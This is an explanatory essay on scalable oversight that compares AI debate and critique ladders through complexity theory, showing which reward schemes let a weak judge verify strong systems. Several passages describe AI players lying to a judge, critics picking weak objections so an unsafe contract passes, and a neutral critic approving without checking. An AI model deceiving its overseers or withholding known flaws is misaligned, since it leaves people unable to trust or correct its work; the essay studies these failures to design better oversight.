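# Critique chains and two-player debate compared by computational complexity

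## The judge's problem and the complexity classes used to describe it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. For example, a language model can draft a contract of several hundred pages, and the client wants to know whether it is safe to sign. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that misplaced commas alone have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so skimming is not enough. But paying experts to read every page of every draft on which a model trains would cost far too much.

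Mathematicians met a similar difficulty in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but gained very little understanding from it. Software can check a proof once somebody has rewritten it in a formal language such as Lean, though Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that if the rewriting contains a mistake, the software verifies a different theorem from the one intended. No such software exists for a contract, because only human judgement settles what its clauses mean.

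### One contract, three formats

Suppose the model reports that the contract is safe. A person with limited time, the judge, has to accept or reject that answer.

With a single adviser, a setup also called consultancy, one AI argues for the answer. It can quote the clauses that protect the client and explain them at length, but nobody earns a reward for arguing the opposite. If clause 14 lets the supplier raise its prices without notice, the judge may never hear about it.

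A critique ladder adds messages to the answer. The first critique, C1, quotes clause 14. C2 disputes C1 on the grounds that clause 212 caps any increase at two per cent, and C3 disputes C2 on the grounds that this cap lapses after a year. The judge then decides, having looked at two clauses out of several hundred. The idea appears in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so one could train a system to point out flaws. But its critique may also be flawed, as may any critique of that critique, and so on.

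In a debate, two AIs take turns making statements, the judge picks a winner, and whatever one AI gains, the other loses. One argues that the contract is safe and the other that it is not. They might well produce the same four messages as the ladder, in the same order, so the difference between the two formats is in the rewards. The designer of a ladder still has to decide what to reward each critic for, and the class of questions the ladder can settle depends on that decision.

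Neither format shows the judge the full reason why a contract is safe or unsafe, which is a tree of every objection, every reply to each objection, and every answer to each reply. Irving and colleagues observe that a debate follows a single path down this tree, and that the path two strong opponents choose is evidence about all the branches they did not take.

### Questions sorted by difficulty

Comparing the formats requires a measure of how hard a question is, which complexity theory provides. This part of computer science sorts problems by the time or memory they require. It classifies decision problems, each of which is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form. For example, "do these two numbers share a factor?" is a decision problem with one question for each pair of numbers. Theorists write L for the set of inputs whose correct answer is yes, so "x is in L" means "the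 answer for x is yes".

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the input. Theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible and exponential-time algorithms as infeasible. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm decides. One example is whether an employer can fill every vacancy with a different qualified candidate. Another is whether two whole numbers have no common factor greater than 1. Euclid's method of repeated remainders answers this in at most about five steps per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

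NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a judge can check quickly. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but once somebody names the 300, a computer can check them with 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. (In the general problem, the size of the group is part of the input.) The standard mathematical example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Any setting that makes the formula true serves as the proof.

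In a coNP problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof, but a "yes" answer may not. One example is whether it is impossible to schedule a conference without a clash. A single workable timetable proves that the answer is no. Another example is whether a logical formula is true under every setting of its variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings, but one setting that makes it false is enough to prove that the answer is no.

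Some problems belong to both classes. One example is deciding whether x has a divisor larger than 1 and no larger than y. A judge can check a "yes" answer if given such a divisor, and a "no" answer if given the complete prime factorisation of x, which shows that every prime factor exceeds y. Both answers can be checked this way even though the Encyclopedia lists factorisation among the problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

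Each higher level of the polynomial hierarchy adds another alternating choice. A problem at level k, written Sigma-k, asks whether there is a first thing such that, for all second things, there is a third thing, and so on for k choices, ending in a quick check. Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday as their example of two moves. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob answers with Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice wins only by opening with the best one. As a yes-or-no question, this could be "is the best destination somewhere cold?", which asks whether there is a cold place such that, for every other place, the judge ranks the cold one at least as high. The mathematical counterpart at level 2 splits the variables of a formula into two groups and asks whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second.

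PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether Black can force a win from a given position in Go, on a board of any size, if the game ends after a set number of moves. A computer can play out one line, note the winner, clear the board and start on the next line, so it needs little memory even though checking every line can take a very long time. The mathematical version is deciding whether a formula with any number of alternating choices is true. "For every x there is a y such that x or y is true" is true because y can be made true. Adding "and, for every z, z is true as well" makes the statement false, because z can be false.

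### Choices as moves in a game

The last example has the form of a contest between two perfect players. At "there is", the choice belongs to a player who wants the judge to say yes. This player finds a suitable choice whenever one exists, and so succeeds exactly when one exists. At "for all", the choice belongs to a player who wants the judge to say no. This player finds a reply that would change the judge's answer if there is one, so if the judge still says yes after the player's best reply, the judge would say yes after any reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the players Verifier and Falsifier, while Irving and colleagues call them Alice and Bob.

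In the table, q is the question and H is the judge's quick check, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

| Class | The correct answer is "yes" when | Who moves before the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| P | H(q) = 1 | nobody |
| NP (Sigma-1) | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | one player seeking yes |
| coNP | ∀x H(q, x) = 1 | one player seeking no |
| Sigma-2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | a player seeking yes, then one seeking no |
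| Sigma-k | k alternating choices, starting with ∃, then H | the two players in turn, k moves in all |
| PSPACE | alternating choices whose number may grow polynomially with the length of q, then H | the two players in turn, with more moves allowed for longer questions |

The bottom two rows differ in whether the number of moves is fixed. The game stays at a fixed level of the hierarchy if the rules allow four moves for every contract, whatever its length, but not if they allow more moves for longer contracts.

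### What the model assumes

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, which can be any polynomial-time algorithm. Their PSPACE theorem also lets the mathematician choose H to suit the problem. For Go, H checks the rules and counts the score. A human judge cannot be designed for the problem in this way. The judge gets a plain-language instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", and applies it with whatever knowledge and blind spots he or she has.

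The players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, each choosing the best available message on the assumption that its opponent will do the same. This is a heavy idealisation. If an objection to the contract exists, the player seeking a no finds it, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. The model therefore excludes flaws that exist but that nobody can find in time. Training by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, can at best approximate optimal play. The paper's central claim about practice is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine whether this holds in any particular setting. They describe the complexity results as analogies and do not expect tractable machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the results to mean that supervision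 by a weak judge need not be what limits a strong system.

A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in that class, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the correct verdict on every input. By this definition, a single written argument reaches NP and debate reaches PSPACE. This is a worst-case standard because the verdict must be correct on every input. An adviser whose format reaches only NP might still serve a client well on most real contracts, and a format that reaches PSPACE might do badly with a tired judge.

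Being correct on every input involves two guarantees. Completeness means that a correct claim wins, and soundness means that a false claim loses. A judge who accepts everything offers perfect completeness and no soundness whatever. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the guarantees for a debate between A, who argues for yes, and B, who argues for no, with two numbers c and s such that 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0:

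- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes and A plays its prescribed strategy, the judge says yes with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is no and B plays its prescribed strategy, the judge says yes with probability at most s, whatever the opponent does.

If nothing in the procedure is random, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between c and s. A claim with a two-thirds chance of winning each independent debate will win at least two out of three about 74 per cent of the time, and longer series do better. In both conditions, one debater argues for the honest side. With a single adviser, soundness demands more of the judge, who must reject every argument for a false claim without help.

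### Human judgement as an oracle

H is an explicit algorithm, so a proof can use its inner steps, but nobody has the code for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add an oracle, O, to represent it. The oracle takes a question encoded as a string of bits and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. The players and the judge can query it but cannot see how it works. For example, they might ask whether an email sent on a Sunday counts as reasonable notice under clause 14. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as a web search result or a sensor reading. In a variant closer to real people, its answers are random, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no another.

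When a player consults the oracle, the answer represents what a trained model has already learned about how people judge things, but when the judge consults it, an actual person has to answer. The number of questions the judge asks therefore measures human effort, and a good protocol keeps it small. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model and has the same aim.

### Separations that nobody has proved

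P lies inside both NP and coNP, each level of the hierarchy lies inside the next, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe that all of these classes differ, but they have not proved it for any two of them, not even P and PSPACE. If P and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time judge could settle every PSPACE question alone, and the formats would be equally powerful. Any claim that debate reaches a larger class than a written argument therefore depends on NP and PSPACE being different.

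If the hierarchy stopped growing at level k, working out who wins a game of any fixed length, even a thousand moves, would be no harder in principle than working out who wins a game of k moves. The Encyclopedia reports that theorists find this implausible, since longer games of chess and Go seem harder to decide.

Experts disagree about how close a proof that P and NP differ is. Fortnow, in his December 2026 post on Computational Complexity, firmly believes that they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof was not far off. OpenAI and Anthropic had just released proofs that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this problem is an algebraic analogue of the P and NP question and has served as a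 warm-up for it since the 1970s.

In October 2026 both companies also said that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that some problems in NP can only be solved by something close to exhaustive search. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. Even a confirmed disproof would not settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search and still take far longer than polynomial time.

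## Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE and a single written argument reaches NP

Irving and colleagues reach PSPACE by starting with a judge, H, who works alone, and adding one move at a time. With no moves, H answers the question unaided, which gives P. They compare this with supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce people's answers. The model can correct random errors in those answers but otherwise cannot improve on them.

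If one player, Alice, sends H a single message x arguing for yes, this gives NP, because her message can be the short proof of a "yes" answer and H can be the quick check of that proof. In machine learning, this corresponds to reinforcement learning with one agent, where a person cannot do the task but can score the result.

A longer message does not help if H must still have time to read it. Alice could write out both sides of an imaginary dispute about the contract, but she would be choosing the objections as well as the replies, and she could leave out clause 14. "For every objection" becomes "there is an objection that I can answer", so the class stays at NP. This limit applies to a written argument, and an adviser who has to answer the judge's questions can prove answers to harder problems.

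Bob moves second and wants H to say no. Alice now needs an x for which H says yes whatever reply y Bob makes, so two-move debate reaches Sigma-2. Each further move adds one level, as this table adapted from Irving and colleagues shows.

| Moves | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P (Sigma-0) | supervised learning |
| 1 | NP (Sigma-1) | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Sigma-2 | two-round games |
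| n, a fixed number | Sigma-n | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | PSPACE | games with a variable number of rounds |

The paper's theorem concerns the last row. Its proof is two sentences long because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula with alternating choices. The proof of that result also shows how to construct a debate.

### Turning a long computation into a short debate

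A program that decides a problem using a polynomial amount of memory can be described completely at any moment by a snapshot of its memory contents, its position in that memory and its next instruction. If a snapshot takes m bits, there are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots. A program that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so a program that finishes must do so within 2ᵐ steps.

Alice claims that the program answers yes, and Bob denies it. The debate runs as follows.

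1. Alice names the final snapshot, in which the program has just answered yes. The claim in dispute is that the program gets from its starting snapshot to this one within 2ᵐ steps.
2. Alice names the snapshot halfway along. Her claim now has two halves, one from the start to the halfway snapshot and one from there to the end.
3. Bob picks the half that he disputes.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that half, then on half of that half, until the claim covers a single step.
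5. H checks whether the second snapshot follows from the first in one step. (H also accepts if the two are identical, which allows for programs that finish early.)

If the program answers yes, Alice names the true halfway snapshot each time, so Bob can only choose between true halves. If the program answers no, Alice's opening claim is false. At least one half of a false claim must be false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half every time, until H is looking at two snapshots that do not fit together.

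A program whose snapshots take 100 bits could run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The debate about its answer needs 100 halvings to narrow the dispute to one step, which H checks.

When the debate is written as a formula, Alice's choices of snapshot are the "there is" quantifiers and Bob's choices of half are the "for all" quantifiers. Each player makes about m choices, and m is polynomial in the length of the question, so every problem in PSPACE has the alternating form that the theorem requires.

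This argument is much older than AI safety. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved it in *Alternation* (1981) for what they named the alternating Turing machine, which can branch into several copies of itself. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at a universal branch, it accepts only if all of them do. An existential branch corresponds to a choice by Alice, and a universal branch to a choice by Bob. The machine's running time is the length of its longest branch, not the total work of all the copies, just as the length of a debate counts only the moves the players actually make.

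Chandra and colleagues adapted the halving step from earlier work by Savitch. If a program uses S units of memory, the alternating machine needs on the order of S halvings, each of which takes on the order of S steps to write down a snapshot, so its total time is proportional to S². They also showed that limiting the machines to a fixed number of switches between existential and universal branches gives exactly the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which accounts for the middle rows of the table.

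*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits them with asking, in different terminology, which arguments between unbounded provers a polynomial-time judge can check. Complexity theorists also used the word "debate" before 2018. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) calls every problem in PSPACE "debatable", meaning that one player can make the verifier accept, whatever the other player says, if and only if the answer is yes. Irving and colleagues introduced a new interpretation, in which the players are trained AI systems and the judge is a person.

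### Why debate goes no further than PSPACE

The theorem shows that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, but it doesn't rule out that debate could settle more. Ruling that out requires showing that a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length.

In the Oxford lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, Goldberg (2022) describes a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false. With 30 variables, the game can be played in 2³⁰ ways, or a little over a billion.

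To find out who wins under optimal play, the computer tries one game after another, as it did for Go. After the first game, it takes back the last move and tries the alternative. If the last move was Alice's, the position before it is a win for her when either option gives a yes; if it was Bob's, both options must give a yes. The computer records the one-bit result, erases everything below that position, steps back one more move and repeats the process until it reaches the start.

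This may take a billion games, but it needs little memory. At any moment the computer holds 30 bits for the current line of play, a few bits of results for each move on that line, and the working space for checking the formula. More generally, a debate of n moves with b bits each needs about n × b bits for the current line, plus the memory that H uses, and both are polynomial. Chandra and colleagues prove the general version, in which the computer stores only the machine's current snapshot and a string recording its position in the tree.

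Debate under these rules therefore reaches PSPACE, and no choice of H takes it further. The judge does not have to read most of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate a verifier must inspect to decide a question of n bits. A number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE, and for nothing beyond PSPACE except problems that PSPACE can solve with a polynomial-length hint shared by all questions of the same length. For a question a million bits long, log n is about 20.

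### Counting the primes up to 64

Halving also works for counting. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting all the primes up to some huge limit, but a limit of 64 is small enough to follow every move. Of the 18 primes up to 64, 11 are below 32 and 7 are above it.

Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She must give a count for each half of the range, and H checks that the two counts add up to 19. Since the true counts add up to 18, at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, she splits that half in two, and they continue.

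| Halving | Range in dispute | Alice's count for it | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–64 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 61–64 |
| 5 | 61–64 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 63–64 |
| 6 | 63–64 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 63 |

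After six halvings, Alice is committed to claiming that 63 is prime. H tests it, finds that 63 is 7 × 9, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the false count in a different half at any stage, but H would then have tested a different number. Her best strategy is to say 18 at the start, because she can then give true counts at every stage and Bob can't successfully dispute either half.

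H has done six additions and tested one number instead of 64. The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. A debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 halvings and one test, whereas the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion.

At each stage H needs to see only the count in dispute and Alice's two new counts. Irving and colleagues point out that debate still reaches PSPACE when the judge sees only a short window of the exchange at a time, though they suspect that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

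The same method can check a simulation, such as a model of a physical process, with Alice giving the system's state at the end and halfway through. It fails if every step involves chance, because Alice can then choose random outcomes that make each step look plausible but the final result wildly improbable, leaving Bob no single step to object to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting debate, especially when the process is chaotic.

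Prime counting is also a favourable case because the two halves combine by addition. Many real judgements rest on several kinds of evidence. One player could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether this gives the right verdict when the parts do not combine simply. For example, a dozen mildly one-sided clauses might make a contract bad even though none would be worth disputing alone.

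### Why the players must be optimal

H tests the number 63 and no other. That single test is evidence about the whole range only because Bob knew where to look.

Suppose Alice falsely claims a total of 19, splits it into 11 for the lower half and 8 for the upper half, and Bob carelessly disputes the lower half. Her count of 11 is correct, so she can tell the truth from then on. H tests some number below 33, finds that Alice described it correctly, and awards her the debate without seeing any sign that her total is wrong.

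The longer the debate, the closer to perfect Bob has to be. Suppose Alice always puts her error in one half. With six halvings, Bob catches her in one debate out of 64 if he picks halves at random, and in about 94 per cent of debates if he picks correctly 99 per cent of the time. With 100 halvings and the same 99 per cent accuracy, he catches her in only 37 per cent of debates. This matters because only long debates take the format beyond the fixed levels of the hierarchy.

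According to *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, earlier researchers had shown that every PSPACE problem remains debatable even if the player arguing for no chooses its messages at random. The verifier in that result tosses a small number of coins and reads a constant number of bits. Bob's extreme fragility therefore comes from the halving protocol and need not affect every debate.

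The players also have to follow the line of argument to its end. In the holiday example, a judge who stopped after the two opening proposals would choose Bali, because it sounds warmer than Alaska. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and a judge who stopped there would choose Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate therefore ends when one player sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

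A player also may not start a new line of argument after losing the old one. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win because he has already shown that Alaska was not the best choice. This rule would be odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other, but it keeps the debate to one path and holds Alice to her opening answer.

Practical systems can only approximate optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that players who are close to optimal will also be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead, though they describe this hope as "far from a solid argument". They also worry that during training both players could learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then have no defence when one of them goes back to lying. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator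 Debate* regards the assumption of unlimited computing power as too strong, and later protocols limit the players' computing power.

### Trusting a verdict that the judge cannot check

In his post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorts several schemes for supervising AI by the complexity classes they reach. He generalises the debate paper's standard, which is that optimal play produces correct answers, and stresses that the human may still be unable to verify those answers. If we count only what a polynomial-time judge can verify, debate drops from PSPACE to NP.

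A novice who watches Black beat White at Go can confirm that both followed the rules and that Black finished ahead. But unless White played perfectly, the result doesn't prove that Black can always win from the opening position, and the novice cannot tell whether White did. Similarly, a debate in which Alice's count of 18 survives doesn't prove that 18 is correct, since a careless Bob would have let 19 survive as well. One commenter on the post wrote that the proof reduces "trusting the model" to trusting that the model has reached the optimal equilibrium.

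Another commenter concluded that the proofs offer little reassurance about real systems:

- People cannot build machines that solve problems outside P.
- Optimal players in these schemes would solve problems outside P. (This assumes that P and PSPACE differ.)
- So people cannot build the optimal players.
- The existing safety arguments are about the optimal players, so they do not establish that the systems people do build are safe.

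A third participant replied that this takes the mathematics too literally. P stands in for what a judge can manage, but it describes actual human ability poorly. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP), but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has limited time. Read as an analogy, the first premise would be that people cannot build machines that solve problems humans cannot solve, which is far less plausible. This participant still thought such proofs worth having, and compared them with a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has unlimited data, but such a proof is still a reason to trust the algorithm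 more.

Irving and colleagues likewise offer their theorem only as an analogy. That answers the objection that the theorem implies that impossible machines can be built, but the last step of the sceptical argument holds under either reading. A proof about perfect players does not establish how often imperfect ones will mislead a judge, and the halving example shows that small lapses can matter a great deal.

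A middle position is also possible, because a player that falls short of the worst-case standard might still play almost perfectly on the questions people actually ask. One commenter gave the example of estimating the aerodynamic efficiency of a wind turbine. An AI might write a clever new program and succeed where people had not, even though the problem was in P all along and nobody had yet programmed a solution. Whether Bob can find the flaw in such an answer depends on the particular problem, and its complexity class gives little guidance.

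Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal players do not automatically carry over to trained models. He did not think this counted against the schemes, but agreed that they would need guarantees that hold when the players are not optimal.

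## Which class a critique ladder reaches

Irving and colleagues call debate the natural limit of the series that begins with flaws in an answer and flaws in those flaws, but they work out complexity classes only for debate itself. The same written chain of critiques can reach a much smaller class if the designer rewards the critics differently. The classes for these other reward schemes follow from the definitions in a few steps, given below.

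Let x be the answer and its supporting argument, and let c1, c2, …, ck be the critiques. Each message has at most polynomial length, and the judge H reads them all. The answer always supports yes.

### Critics who share a goal

Suppose the designer trains the answerer and the critics as a team, and all of them earn a reward if the judge accepts that the contract is safe. C1 might object that page 3 misspells the client's name, and C2 might reply that the signature page spells it correctly. The judge then sees an objection and a reply, but neither critic mentions clause 14.

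The judge says yes under optimal play when

∃x ∃c1 ∃c2 … ∃ck H(q, x, c1, …, ck) = 1.

This formula describes a problem in NP, for the following reasons.

1. Write all the messages one after another as a single string w. If the number of messages and the length of each are polynomial, so is the length of w.
2. Messages that make H output 1 exist exactly when a string w that makes H output 1 exists.
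3. The formula therefore reduces to ∃w H(q, w) = 1, which is the definition of NP.

The ladder also handles every problem in NP, because the answerer can put the short proof in x and H can ignore the critiques. A shared-goal ladder therefore reaches exactly NP, whether it has one critique or n². If everyone is instead rewarded for "no", it reaches coNP. A single adviser could do as much as the ladder by writing out both sides of the dispute.

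Rewarding the whole team for a correct verdict, whichever way it goes, only works on practice questions, because the designer must already know the correct verdict.

### Critics who oppose each other

In an opposed ladder, C1 earns its reward by overturning the answer, so it is rewarded when the judge says no. C2 earns its reward by overturning C1, which leaves the answer standing, so it is rewarded when the judge says yes. C3 is rewarded for a no, and the rewarded verdict keeps alternating up the ladder.

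For example, suppose the question is whether any wording of clause 14 would protect the client from the supplier.

- The answer proposes a wording, and C1 describes something the supplier could do under it. The question becomes "is there a wording such that, for every action by the supplier, the client comes to no harm?", which has the form of Sigma-2.
- C2 adds a remedy open to the client. The question becomes "is there a wording such that, for every action by the supplier, there is a remedy that makes good the harm?", which has the form of Sigma-3.
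- C3 adds a way for the supplier to defeat the remedy, which gives Sigma-4.

An answer followed by k critiques has the same formula as a debate of k + 1 moves, so the results about debate carry over. With a fixed number k of critiques, the ladder reaches Sigma-(k+1). If the number of critiques grows polynomially with the length of the question, the ladder reaches PSPACE and no further. Players who share a goal and play optimally achieve the same result whether a separate critic writes each level or one system writes all the messages on its side.

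The designer must reward every critic according to the verdict at the end of the ladder. If C1 instead collects its reward as soon as its own message persuades the judge, it has no reason to prefer an objection that will survive C2's reply. If clause 14 and the misspelt name would both alarm the judge at first, C1 may choose the misspelt name. C2 then explains it away, and the judge approves an unsafe contract.

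Debate is the limit of the series in the sense that its length can grow. All the opposed ladders of fixed length together reach only the polynomial hierarchy, which is probably smaller than PSPACE. PSPACE has complete problems, which are at least as hard as any other problem in the class. One of them is deciding whether a formula with any number of alternating choices is true. If opposed ladders of ten messages could settle that problem, ten messages would be enough for everything in PSPACE, and the hierarchy would stop growing at level ten.

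### Counting changes of side

Any run of consecutive messages with the same goal can be merged in the same way as the messages of a shared-goal ladder. The number of times the goal changes along the ladder therefore determines the complexity class.

A ladder that begins with an argument for yes and changes side s times reaches Sigma-(s+1), however many messages each side sends in a row. Suppose three critics in turn attack an answer, each looking for a different flaw, then two defenders reply, and a final critic responds to the defenders. Counting the answer, this ladder has seven messages in four blocks, which argue yes, no, yes and no. It changes side three times, so it reaches Sigma-4, the same class as an answer followed by three critiques that each oppose the message before. Chandra and colleagues count the same way in their result about machines that switch a fixed number of times between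 existential and universal branches.

This rule assumes optimal play, in which a single critic would find any flaw that exists and additional critics would contribute nothing. In practice, three critics are more likely than one to notice clause 14, which is a good reason to have them.

### Critics free to give either verdict

In a neutral ladder, a critic may argue for either verdict and earns a reward if the judge accepts that verdict. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also assigns no side to its critics. Each critic reads a pair of earlier messages and gives its own answer.

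A neutral critic earns as much from a false verdict that the judge accepts as from a true one. To be correct on every question, the judge must therefore never accept an argument for a false verdict. In other words, the judge should trust a verdict only when it comes with a proof that he or she can check. This imposes two conditions:

- If the correct answer is yes, a short proof of "yes" must exist, and nothing may pass as a proof of "no".
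- If the correct answer is no, a short proof of "no" must exist, and nothing may pass as a proof of "yes".

The first condition puts the problem in NP and the second puts it in coNP, so one neutral critic can handle exactly the problems in both. The earlier question about the divisors of x is one. Satisfiability probably isn't, because nobody knows how to give a short proof for every formula that has no satisfying setting.

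Unless NP and coNP are equal, a neutral critic therefore reaches a smaller class than an adviser who must argue for "yes", even though the critic has more freedom. If an adviser rewarded only for "yes" cannot produce a satisfying setting, the judge can conclude that none exists. The judge can't conclude this from a neutral critic's "no", because the critic may have chosen that verdict even though a satisfying setting exists.

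Adding a second neutral critic does not let the judge decide problems outside NP. The second critic's proof could rely on answers to side questions that the first critic can settle, so the judge would in effect be checking it with an oracle for a problem in both NP and coNP. By a standard result, such problems are "low" for NP, meaning that an oracle for one does not enlarge NP.

1. Take any proof that relies on answers from the oracle.
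2. After each side question, write down its answer and a short proof of that answer. A short proof exists whether the answer is yes or no.
3. The judge checks these attached proofs instead of asking the oracle. The whole document is longer but still polynomial in length.

The same replacement works for proofs of "no", so two levels of neutral critics still handle only problems in both NP and coNP. Repeating the argument gives the same result for any fixed number of levels. The argument would fail if the oracle could answer every question in NP, because its "no" answers would have no short proofs to attach.

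When the number of levels grows, the class stays the same if the ladder is a single written document in which every trusted verdict comes with its proof, because the whole document is then one polynomial-length proof. But each level could instead be a separately trained system that the next level can consult. If every check then involves two side questions, and each of those involves two more, there are over a billion proofs to attach after 30 levels. The judge cannot read that many and has to trust the lower levels.

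This kind of trust can add a great deal of power. Suppose the system at level i has to say what state a program will be in after 2ⁱ steps. The judge can check the answer by asking level i − 1 what state the program reaches after the first 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps, then asking it what state the program reaches 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps after that. If every level is perfectly trained, a polynomial number of levels is enough to follow any PSPACE program to its end. The critics never take opposite sides, but the judge has to rely on answers that come without a readable proof.

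| Ladder | Each critic earns a reward when | Class with k critiques, k fixed | Class when the number of critiques grows polynomially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-goal | the final verdict is yes | NP | NP |
| Opposed | it overturns the level before it | Sigma-(k+1) | PSPACE |
| Neutral, with a proof for every trusted verdict | the judge accepts its verdict | both NP and coNP | both NP and coNP |

### What a critic's failure is worth

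An opposed ladder reaches higher levels of the hierarchy because the judge can treat a critic's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none. For example, the claim "No clause lets the supplier raise prices without notice" covers every clause and every combination of clauses, so it may have no short proof. If a critic who would be rewarded for finding a counterexample finds none, the judge can use that failure in place of a proof.

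The strength of this evidence depends on how good the critic is. Suppose half of all contracts of this type contain a serious flaw, and the judge always recognises a false objection. If the critic would find an existing flaw 90 per cent of the time, its failure to find one lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it would find the flaw only half the time, the chance falls to about 33 per cent. The "for all" in the formula corresponds to a critic that never misses a flaw, so its failure to find one lowers the chance to zero.

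Rewards matter for the same reason. A critic on a shared-goal ladder gets a higher reward if it doesn't mention clause 14, so the judge can't infer anything from its silence. A neutral critic can get its reward by declaring the contract safe without checking it.

### A question that needs a growing number of rounds

Whether an answer and three critiques are enough depends on the question. A designer might choose that limit because most disputes between people end after a few exchanges, but a fixed limit is inadequate for at least one type of question.

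Suppose a contract has n optional clauses, and therefore 2ⁿ possible versions. The judge can read any one version and approve or reject it. The problem is to decide whether the number of approved versions is even. This problem is artificial, but it is a useful test because it has no obvious shortcut. Changing the judge's verdict on any single version would change the answer.

A debate can settle the question by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example, except that Alice says only whether each count is odd or even. If both halves are odd, for example, the total must be even. After n halvings, only one version is still in dispute, and the judge reads it.

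If the rules allow only r rounds, however large n is, Alice must divide the range into more than two parts in each round to get down to one version. With B parts per round, r rounds can cover B^r versions, so B must be at least 2^(n/r) to cover all 2^n.

| Optional clauses (n) | Claims per round with 3 rounds | Claims per round with 10 rounds | Claims per round with n rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 8 | 2 |
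| 300 | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | 2³⁰, or about a billion | 2 |

With 30 clauses, a three-round debate is tedious but possible. With 300 clauses, it would need more claims than anyone could write down, while a 300-round debate would still need only two claims per round.

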